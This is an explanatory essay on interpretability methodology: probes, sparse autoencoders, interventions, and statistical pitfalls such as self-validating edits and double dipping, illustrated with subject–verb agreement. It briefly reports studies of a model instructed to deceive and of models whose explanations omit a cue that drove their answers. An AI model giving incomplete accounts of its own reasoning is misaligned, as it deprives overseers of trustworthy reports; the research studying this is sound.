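# Separating interpretation from validation in interpretability studies

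## The two stages of an interpretability study

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and what steps it uses to turn the input into an output. These steps are learned in training, not written by a person, and they take the form of millions or billions of numbers. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers do. An interpretability study has two stages. In the interpretation stage, researchers extract a claim about the network, for instance that a certain pattern of internal numbers stands for "plural". In the validation stage, they test the claim, often by changing the pattern and observing how the network then behaves.

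In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work in much the same way. Researchers break a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues treat a description as only a hypothesis until it is validated, and write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". They judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. In many studies, researchers check a description by applying a different method of description and seeing whether the two agree. In others, they predict the effect of switching a part off, replace a part with a handmade substitute, or try their method on a small network whose algorithm they already know.

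Our example throughout is whether a language model represents the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural). A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would give the wrong answer for the second. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-1b, a small open model, gets both members of such a pair right 94.8% of the time. The paper points out that to do this, a model must store the subject's number, carry it to the place where the verb comes, and use it there to pick the verb form.

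### Reading an activation

At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation and written x below. Pythia-70m, an even smaller model, has six layers and 512 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention is the only component of a layer that moves information between token positions, so it must carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's probabilities come from these scores.

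The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much by themselves. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) explain in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that this is because a network could store "noun", "singular" and "animal" in three separate numbers or mix them across the same numbers, and its output would be the same if we ignore nonlinear steps. Researchers therefore mostly look for directions, which are patterns across the whole vector.

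The simplest way to find one is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe for grammatical number computes σ(θ·x + b), where θ is a learned direction, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained such probes on BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. For nouns and visible verbs, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. At the position of a masked verb, they removed none of it at the input and nearly all of it by the middle layers, as one would expect if information about number moves there from the noun.

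A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained, the encoder computes

z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ)

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_d z + b_d, and training makes the squared distance between x and x̂ small. The list z is much longer than x, but only a few dozen of its entries are nonzero for any one token. Training does not say what a feature means, so someone has to look at the tokens that activate it. One Pythia-70m feature responds to "balloons", "lamps" and "kernels", another mainly to plural words for people. An earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), traced agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across a relative clause to two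 sets of SAE features, and found that the sets share over 85% of their members.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. Researchers multiply an activation from a middle layer of the model by the unembedding matrix, as though it came from the final layer. This gives scores for "is" and "are" at the middle layer. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens adds a learned linear transformation to fix this.

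### Changing an activation

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and let the model continue running from the changed value. In an ablation, they replace part of the activation with zero or its average. In patching, they copy that part from another run, for example from the sentence with "keys" into the sentence with "key". They can also add a steering vector v to the activation x, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. An obvious choice of v for grammatical number is the average activation on plural nouns minus the average on singular ones.

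Yao and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a quantity G, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. Write G_key for its value on the original sentences, G_keys for its value when the subject changes number, and G_patch for its value when only the patched components come from the other sentence. Then

sufficiency = (G_key − G_patch) / (G_key − G_keys)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had as large an effect as changing the word itself. A second measure, necessity, is how much of the preference disappears when the researchers replace the same components with their averages. Using these two measures, they traced most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head.

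### Read, edit, write back

Probes, SAEs and the logit lens look rather different, but the interventions built on them have a common form. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, needed one in order to compare the methods on a single benchmark, and wrote it in three steps:

z = f(x), z′ = Edit(z), x′ = g(z′)

The extraction map f converts the activation into features that a person can interpret. The edit changes one of these features. The function g then converts the edited features back into an activation, x′, and the model continues from there.

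| Method | Reading, f | Writing back, g | Edit for "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | σ(θ·x + b), a single probability | None needed: add a multiple of θ to x | Push x towards the plural side |
| SAE | The encoder, giving a sparse list of features | The decoder | Raise the plural-noun feature |
| Logit lens | The unembedding matrix, giving one score per token | A low-rank pseudoinverse of that matrix | Raise the score of "are" |

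Only the SAE comes with its own g. A probe reduces an activation of hundreds of numbers to a single number, which isn't enough to recover the activation, so researchers usually skip z and move x directly along the probe's direction. For the logit lens, the natural g would be the inverse of the unembedding matrix, but computing it is numerically unstable, so Bhalla and colleagues use an approximate inverse. For the lenses and the SAE, they set the chosen feature to α times the largest value in z, which makes it the dominant feature when α is above 1.

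Writing the activation back also introduces error. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs explain roughly 80 to 90% of the variance in most of the activations they reconstruct, so passing an activation through f and g changes it even without an edit. Some researchers avoid this error by leaving x in place and subtracting only the contribution of the feature they want to remove.

The procedure gives fairly clear results on the running example. Solinsky and Pakhomov took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, swapped the value of one feature between them, and measured how far the model's preference over 367 verb pairs moved towards that of the other sentence. In Pythia-70m, on sentences with a relative clause, swapping the strongest feature of the word embeddings (the activations before the first layer) moved plural sentences 64% of the way to singular, but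 singular sentences only 21% of the way to plural. Nearly all the number features they found in the embeddings mark the plural. They conclude that the model treats singular as the default and plural as the marked case. Llama-3.1-8b, a larger model, also mainly marks the plural, but the swap moved singular sentences 69% of the way to plural and plural sentences only 46% of the way to singular.

In this scheme, interpretation ends when the researcher has fixed f and said what the chosen feature stands for. Validation begins with the edit and includes g, the rest of the model's run, and the readout used to decide whether the edit worked. The readout can be a probe, the model's own output, a human or a judge model. An SAE's encoder belongs to interpretation and its decoder to validation, though the two were trained together. A probe is also used in both stages if the direction that identified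 "plural" is reused for the edit. Such overlap between the stages can let a false claim pass validation.

### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers need to intervene on the model even when they have a good probe, because a probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. The model may carry the information without using it, or may use it in a different form from the one the probe found. Lasri and colleagues note that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that extractability does not guarantee use.

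They tested whether BERT uses grammatical number by erasing it. They trained a probe with direction θ, removed that direction from every activation by multiplying by I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖², and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could detect number. Erasing the noun's number at the noun, in the layers up to the eighth, made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but applying the erasure learned from nouns at the position of the masked verb had almost no effect. BERT stores number differently in the two places, so a probe's success on nouns is little evidence of what BERT uses at the verb.

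Newer work finds the same gap in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the probe into SAE features. Removing 16 probe-only features, which the probe weights heavily but to which the model's answer is not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of the answers. Removing 16 shared features, which rank high on both counts, flipped 13%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's own reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. Part of the difference in flipped answers comes from the design, because the researchers picked the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the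 other, the shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only ones, but the gap was small, 12% against 8.5%.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a property could be read linearly from a Gemma model's activations, but steering along it did not control the model's behavior. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which relations between concepts could be decoded in all four models, but the same directions only weakly affected word predictions in Qwen3 14B.

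Researchers therefore turn to interventions as a stronger test than probes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate how much each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. A successful intervention supports the stronger claim that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

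The running example illustrates that last limit. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly and consistently produces plural verbs when they set it by hand at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". When they left the feature alone, its value in these phrases followed the number of "dog", but the next verb has to agree with "man". So the feature can force a plural verb, but the model does not use it for that purpose in this construction. They now also require that a feature's natural values separate the singular cases from the plural ones, a check that involves no intervention.

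### What the two stages can share

An intervention is a strong test only in so far as its result depends on the claim and not on how the researchers arrived at the claim. There are four things that the interpretation stage can pass on to the validation stage:

- Data: a researcher picks the features that most affect agreement in a set of sentences, and then reports their effect on those same sentences.
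- Transformation: one SAE supplies the plural feature through its encoder, writes the edit through its decoder, and reads the edited activation to confirm that it is now "plural".
- Training objective: distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation holds a concept, takes its training signal from interventions, and researchers then score the result by how well interventions on it succeed.
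- Judge: a language model writes a description of a feature, and the same model decides whether the description is right.

A study can separate the stages in one of these respects but not in another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an agreement experiment uses separate sentence templates and separate words for calibration, feature selection, validation, test and confirmation. This divides the data about as strictly as possible, but each SAE still provides both the candidate features and the edits. Yao and colleagues searched for neurons on 400 sentence pairs, treated the scores as a "hypothesis generator", and tested the candidates on other pairs, but they used the same log ratio of verb probabilities to guide the search and score the test. The stages can also overlap partially. Bhalla and colleagues had Llama3.1-8b grade the coherence of text from several edited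 models, including the closely related Llama3-8b, and compared its grades with those of human raters.

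## Why a transformation cannot validate itself

A successful test supports a claim only if the test would probably have failed had the claim been false. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls this the severity requirement in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025). A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kg is right for a person who weighs 70 kg, but nobody learns that person's weight from it.

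Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. A success multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(success if the claim is true) / P(success if the claim is false)

If a false claim passes as surely as a true one, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Leakage occurs when the interpretation stage influences the test result other than through the truth of the claim. It makes false claims more likely to pass. Transformation reuse is a form of leakage in which the same learned map both extracts the interpretation and tests it. For a linear probe, one line of algebra shows that a false claim is then certain to pass.

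### Editing along the probe's own direction

Take a probe with direction w and an activation h (θ and x in the previous section). Leaving out the constant, the probe's reading is w·h, and a positive reading means "plural". To make the activation more plural, researchers add αw to it, where α is a positive number. The new reading is

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α(w·w) = w·h + α‖w‖²

The squared length ‖w‖² is always positive, so the reading always rises. Once α exceeds −w·h/‖w‖², a "singular" reading becomes "plural".

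This calculation does not involve the model. The probe's reading rises by α‖w‖² whether the model uses w to choose verbs, w merely correlates with plural subjects, or w is random. If a researcher edits along w and checks the edit with the same probe, the check confirms only that ‖w‖² is positive.

Other maps behave similarly. If f has an exact inverse g, then f(g(z′)) = z′, so reading the edited activation with f returns the edit. An SAE's decoder is not an exact inverse of its encoder, but training pushes the two towards undoing each other, so when researchers raise a feature, the encoder will usually give it a higher value. With a nonlinear probe, researchers can adjust the activation step by step to reduce the probe's own error on the label "plural". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) edits BERT's activations in this way but evaluates the edits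 with separately trained probes.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), where a is positive when the subject is plural and b is positive when the noun nearest the verb is plural. In most sentences the subject and the nearest noun are the same word or agree in number, so a and b are correlated. The model chooses between the singular and plural verb using only the sign of a.

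A probe with w = (0, 1) reads only b, but it predicts the subject's number well because of the correlation. For a sentence where both nouns are singular, h = (−1, −1), and an edit with α = 2 changes the activation to (−1, 1). The probe's output goes from −1 to 1, so it now predicts "plural", but a is still −1 and the model still produces a singular verb.

Now take w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2.8. The activation becomes (−1 + 1.68, −1 + 2.24) = (0.68, 1.24). The reading goes from −1.4 to 1.4, and this time a also becomes positive, so the verb changes.

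| Probe w | α | Edited activation | Probe's reading | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 → 1 | Still singular |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | (0.68, 1.24) | −1.4 → 1.4 | Becomes plural |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | (−1.24, −0.68) | −0.2 → 0.2 | Still singular |

Each value of α is the amount that gives the sentence the same probe reading as a fully plural sentence with activation (1, 1). In the last row, the edit pushes *a* in the wrong direction, but the probe's reading still flips.

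The three probes are equally successful when judged by their own readings. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Looking at the verb distinguishes the hypotheses in this case, because the rule that turns a into a verb does not depend on w.

### The same failure in trained models

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found real probes that behave like w = (0, 1). They compared two ways of fitting a linear probe for a numerical property. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the prediction error and nothing else. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights. Along each principal direction v of the activations (the directions in which they vary independently), the probe's weight is

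weight on v = covariance of v with the property / (variance along v + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight, even if its covariance with the property is tiny and the model makes no use of it.

In one test, researchers gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", copied the component along a probe's direction from one person's activation to another's, and measured how far the decade the model then predicted was from the first person's birth decade. The OLS probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for the ridge probe. But copying the component along the OLS direction left the error in the model's answer at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Using the ridge direction reduced it to 7.1.

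Their other test used a small transformer that predicts the output of a process with three hidden states. They calculated each edit by inverting the probe as far as possible, so that its reading would change by exactly the intended amount. If they had used the probe to evaluate the edits, every edit would have counted as a perfect success. But when they measured the effect on the model's output, the OLS edits had an error of 0.214, about a hundred times that of the ridge edits.

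Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem in only one of the two models. In Llama-2-7B, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples. In the small transformer, the OLS probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on new examples, and editing along it still had almost no effect. Splitting the data guards against choosing and testing a hypothesis on the same examples, but it does not fix transformation reuse, because a correlation can hold in new data even if the model does not use it.

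*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two models trained on images and text. A probe limited to a single direction was informative in both models. Editing along that direction had a spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but −7.3 points in BAGEL, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

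### Three grades of design

How much a successful edit is worth depends on what the researchers fitted the map to and what they let decide the result.

| Design | What the map is fitted to | Judge of the edit | Can a false claim fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | Anything | The same map | No |
| Output-trained | The model's output after the edit | The model's output | Only if training finds no way to change the output |
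| Independently fitted | Labels or activations | The model's output | Yes |

In a self-judged design, success is guaranteed or nearly so, and should not count as evidence. Measuring success by the model's output does not always avoid this problem. At the last layer, if we ignore a normalisation step, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals d·h, where h is the activation and d is the difference between the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix. Adding αd to the activation therefore raises this logit difference by α‖d‖². This is the same calculation as for the probe, and it holds for any two tokens, even in an untrained model. A logit-lens edit near the last layer is close to this case.

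In an output-trained design, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers train the map until the edit has the effect they want. The effect then shows that editing this location can change the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the model represents the named concept there, because training can produce the same effect through a route that doesn't involve the concept. Emneby and colleagues, who used DAS as a reference point for their probes, remark that its success at interventions is about as surprising as a probe's success at prediction, since each method is trained for that task.

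*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that treating a successful edit as evidence of localization can be badly misleading. The paper starts from an earlier finding that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model seemed to encode truthfulness. Probes on these heads were the best at separating true answers from false ones. Adding the average difference between the heads' activations on true and false answers made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

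Wang and Veitch then trained the edits directly to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edits worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Trained edits at random heads often worked just as well. The researchers also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the single edit was as effective. None of the five had high probe accuracy. So the claim that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads passes this test, but so does the same claim about many other sets of heads.

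Training can even produce edits that work mostly through a pathway the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on all the ordinary prompts in the experiment, but can change the answer if an edit activates them. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successful edits depended on them. For three of the four kinds of pathway, when DAS was trained on a model with the pathways in place, 81–100% of its successful edits on a task with "he" and "she" worked mostly through them. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

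An independently fitted design gives the claim a real chance to fail, so a success is stronger evidence. The OLS probes and the BAGEL direction failed, as did the attempt by Lasri and colleagues to erase number at BERT's masked verb with directions learned from nouns. This is the grade to aim for, though it is not always clearly distinct from an output-trained design. Emneby and colleagues fitted each ridge probe only to predict the property, but they chose λ by how well the edits worked. The output therefore had some influence on the map, though only through the choice among about a dozen already fitted probes.

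Comparing locations can also fail to separate interpretation from validation. The original truthfulness experiment used statistics of the same activations to choose both which heads to edit and what to add there. Wang and Veitch point out that at a head where the probe does poorly, the estimated vector may be mostly noise. Editing random heads may therefore have worked less well because the added vectors were worse, not because those heads matter less to truthfulness.

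### Is some reuse unavoidable?

One might object that researchers have to intervene on what they found. If the claim is that w stands for "plural", the test has to change the activation along w, because editing along another direction would test a different claim.

This is true, but it justifies using w only to make the edit, not to decide whether the edit worked. In the two-number model, the edit along (0, 1) uses the probe's direction and is still a fair test, because the model's rule for choosing the verb does not depend on the probe. The test becomes worthless only when the researcher judges the edit by the probe's output instead of the verb.

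Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the data that suggested a hypothesis can also support it. Mayo (2008) argues that the answer should depend on the severity of the test, not on the reuse itself. In one of Mayo's examples, we measure a kitchen table and construct an estimate of its length to fit the measurement. The measurement is still good evidence for the estimate, because a table of another length would have given a different number. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober doubted that severity can separate good reuse from bad, and Mayo replied that they had misread the criterion. We do not need to settle that dispute for a self-judged linear probe, because we can calculate that a false claim passes every time.

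The criterion for success must also be independent. Suppose researchers count an edit as successful if *some* strength α changes the verb. In the two-number model, the direction (0.01, 1) consists almost entirely of b, but with α = 101 it moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (0.01, 100), which changes the verb. In a real model, most random directions overlap at least slightly with something that affects the output, so a large enough α can make many of them look meaningful. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

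Limiting the edit to values that occur naturally helps a lot. Copying the reading along (0.01, 1) from the plural activation (1, 1) moves a only from −1 to about −0.98, and the verb stays singular. Emneby and colleagues used this kind of swap in Llama-2-7B.

Using the probe to set the strength can also hide a real effect. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's reading becomes positive once α passes 1.4, but the value of a becomes positive only when α passes about 1.67. A researcher who stops at α = 1.5 because the probe already gives "plural" will see no change in the verb and may wrongly reject the direction. It is better to choose the strength, the verbs to compare and the size of effect that counts as success before looking at the results.

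### When the edit adds something new

Even with an independently fitted map and the model's output as the judge, an edit can succeed by putting in information that the model never used. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with an activation of four numbers and three hidden units. The network assigns an input to class A if any of the units is active, and otherwise to class B. The third unit is active only when

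h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ > 0

This never happens for natural inputs of either class. The natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class-B ones are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Nobody trained this vector to change the output. Adding it to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum for the third unit is now 0.5, the other two units stay inactive, and the network answers A. The edit therefore works entirely through a unit that natural class-A inputs never activate. For the other class-B activation, the same edit also produces the answer A, but through the first unit, which one of the natural class-A inputs does use, so the answers alone don't distinguish the two cases.

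Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. Both edits support the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but the edit that works through the third unit does not support the claim that the network normally recognises class A in this way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a version of the problem for patching. Its toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 without patching. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the third number, which is the one the network normally uses. The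 patch gets this result by using the difference in the first number between the two inputs to change the second number, which affects the output.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using a direction trained with DAS. In each example, one person gives something to another, and the model had to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Patching this direction inside a layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output reduced this effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference.

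*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It shows that in the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) fails the same check, even though it carries the x that the network actually uses. If we remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, a patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. The reply also reports that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and treats this as a failure to find anything.

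The toy calculation is a good reason not to reject a direction on this check alone. It does not explain why one direction in GPT-2 had an effect that the whole layer lacked. Either the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, or the patch created a signal that was not there. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in as many layers as their results would require.

It is still unclear how often this happens in ordinary studies. In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen kept later neurons within their usual ranges for when the model gives the same answer, and checked whether successful edits lost their effect. For the standard types of edit, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. An exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the most obvious directions. When they excluded only a few directions, about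 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B showed this dependence.

They also ran the check on models with planted pathways, where they knew the right answer. It caught 80–94% of the successes that came through a planted pathway when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones did not solve the problem either. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

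## Splitting the data between finding and testing

A direction can pass a test by luck even if researchers fitted it independently and judged it by the model's own output. Researchers usually measure the effects of hundreds or thousands of features on a set of sentences and report the strongest. If they report its effect on the same sentences they used to pick it, they are double dipping, which means choosing and testing a hypothesis on the same data.

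### The best of a thousand

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 SAE features one at a time and measures how much each ablation changes the model's preference for the plural verb, averaged over 400 sentences. The model always gives the same output for the same sentence, so the noise comes from the choice of sentences. A feature whose effect averages zero over all sentences of this kind will still raise the preference in some and lower it in others, so its average over a sample of 400 won't be exactly zero. The standard error is the typical size of that difference from zero.

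Suppose also that none of the features has a real average effect. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all of them fall below t standard errors is Φ(t)¹⁰⁰⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is one half at t ≈ 3.2, so the largest estimate will typically be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. If the researcher had named one of these features in advance, its estimate would be that high less than once in a thousand tries. On fresh sentences, the top feature's expected effect is zero, because its high estimate in the first sample was due to chance.

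The best of 100 useless features appears to have an effect of about 2.5 standard errors, and the best of 10,000 about 3.8. Using more sentences doesn't help, because 100 times as many make both the standard error and the top feature's apparent effect ten times smaller, which leaves the effect at 3.2 standard errors. Real effects are overestimated too, since picking the largest estimate favours features whose errors happen to be positive.

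One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. For 1,000 features, dividing the usual 5% error rate by 1,000 raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 4.1. This limits false discoveries, but researchers still overestimate the winning feature's effect, and they have to know how many things they tried. Testing the winning feature on new data avoids both problems.

### The warning from brain imaging

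Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity at around 100,000 places in the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually study only some of them in detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned of "double dipping" in this field and showed how badly it can mislead.

They used recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the recordings to pick the voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the recordings, training a classifier on odd-numbered runs and testing it on even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the viewer's task with over 90% accuracy. When they replaced the brain activity with random numbers, they got equivalent results.

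Picking the voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for object type fell to about 75%, which was still significant, but accuracy for the task fell to chance.

The original analysis looked properly split because the classifier had never been trained on the test runs, but the earlier step had already leaked information from them. An interpretability study makes the same mistake if it uses all its sentences to pick the 20 features that best separate singular from plural, and only then divides the sentences into training and test sets for a probe on those features.

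Double dipping can also distort a real finding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 runs, they found a false difference between A and B that was significant at the 5% level.

Of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the distorted result.

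### Which choices count as fitting

A choice counts as fitting if the researchers might have chosen differently had the results on these examples been different. In the running example, this can include:

- the layer and token position
- the feature or direction, and how many features to edit together
- the threshold for including a component
- the steering strength
- the prompt template
- the verbs to compare and the measure of success
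- the sentences to leave out

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts removing outliers and dividing the data into subgroups as circular if researchers choose the criterion retrospectively and it affects the result. A written label for a feature is also fitted to the examples its author read, so scoring the label on those examples is double dipping.

Combining twelve layers, five strengths and four templates gives 240 versions of an experiment. If none of them had a real effect and their results were independent, the best result would still be expected to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

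Researchers can safely select and test on the same data if the quantity they select on is statistically independent of the one they test, but this is harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose they select features that are highly active on singular and plural sentences combined, then test the difference between the two. With 900 plural sentences and 100 singular ones, the singular average is noisier, so the selected features will tend to be ones whose singular average was too high by chance. This biases the difference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data unless researchers have demonstrated independence.

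### Assigning examples to the sets

Near-duplicates such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" should be in the same set, and "The key to the drawer" probably should be too. If near-duplicates are split between the sets, the test set partly repeats the data used for fitting. Assigning whole groups, such as all the sentences about keys, instead of single sentences avoids this.

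How to group the data before splitting it depends on the claim. To claim that a feature works for nouns in general, researchers should test it on new nouns, and to claim that it works for agreement in general, they should also test it on new sentence templates. The agreement experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used different nouns and different templates for fitting and testing. If a dataset combines every noun with every template, splitting both in half this way leaves half of the sentences unused, because they pair a noun from one half with a template from the other.

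Related examples also make a result look more certain than it is. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined an issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of papers treated related observations as independent, and that another 36% may have done the same. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, 50 for each of 20 nouns, and the effects for sentences with the same noun have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 sentences then carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling nouns rather than sentences.

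When data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. In each round, they have to repeat every choice that depends on the data, including the selection of features, using only the remaining data. If different rounds select different features, the average score measures the selection procedure rather than any one feature.

### When to freeze the analysis

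Before they see any results on the test set, researchers should fix and write down every choice in the list above, the number of test examples, the result that would count as success and what they will conclude if the test fails. If they change the method after seeing the results, the test set has become part of the fitting data, and they need a new test set.

It helps to split the data early. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how double dipping often spreads over months, as researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they no longer know which came first. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can often write new test sentences easily.

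### A worked design with 2,116 items

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies this kind of protocol to models' explanations of their own answers. Each item is a multiple-choice question preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses the cue internally when it explains its answer.

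| Set | Items | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 202 | Build and revise the method, choose the layer |
| Selection | 298 | Run the method once to check that it works mechanically |
| Test | 1,616 | Run the final analysis |

Eftekharizadeh assigned items to the three sets using a hash, a fixed function that turns each item's identifier into an effectively random number. This meant nobody could move an item after seeing its result. Eftekharizadeh ranked the items by hash within each type of question, so every type appears in all three sets and the test covers new questions of familiar types.

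The method estimates a vector for each answer option so that the difference between two vectors predicts how the activation changes when the cue names one option instead of the other. An early version used a single direction for all options and failed on the development set, because the cue can name any of up to seven options. Eftekharizadeh replaced that version before using it in any intervention.

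To choose the layer, Eftekharizadeh fitted the vectors on four fifths of the development items used and measured how well they predicted the activation changes in the remaining fifth. The choice did not depend on the effect of any intervention. The interventions, which had no adjustable strength, either erased the activation's component along the cue direction or replaced that component with its value under the other cue. The score measured how far the model's next-token probabilities, just before the explanation, moved towards those under the other cue. A score of 1 means the intervention had as large an effect as changing the cue.

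Eftekharizadeh fixed the test sample sizes in advance at 200, 340 and 500 items for the three models. The software ran the test analysis only on an explicit command, blocked repeats of completed runs and allowed no more than three runs. These runs differed only in their random control directions. An edit passed only if its effect was distinguishable from zero and the control directions reproduced clearly less than half of that effect.

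None of the three main models passed. The vectors explained 94–97% of the variation in activation changes on the test set, but the edits had very little effect. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, and directions fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of it.

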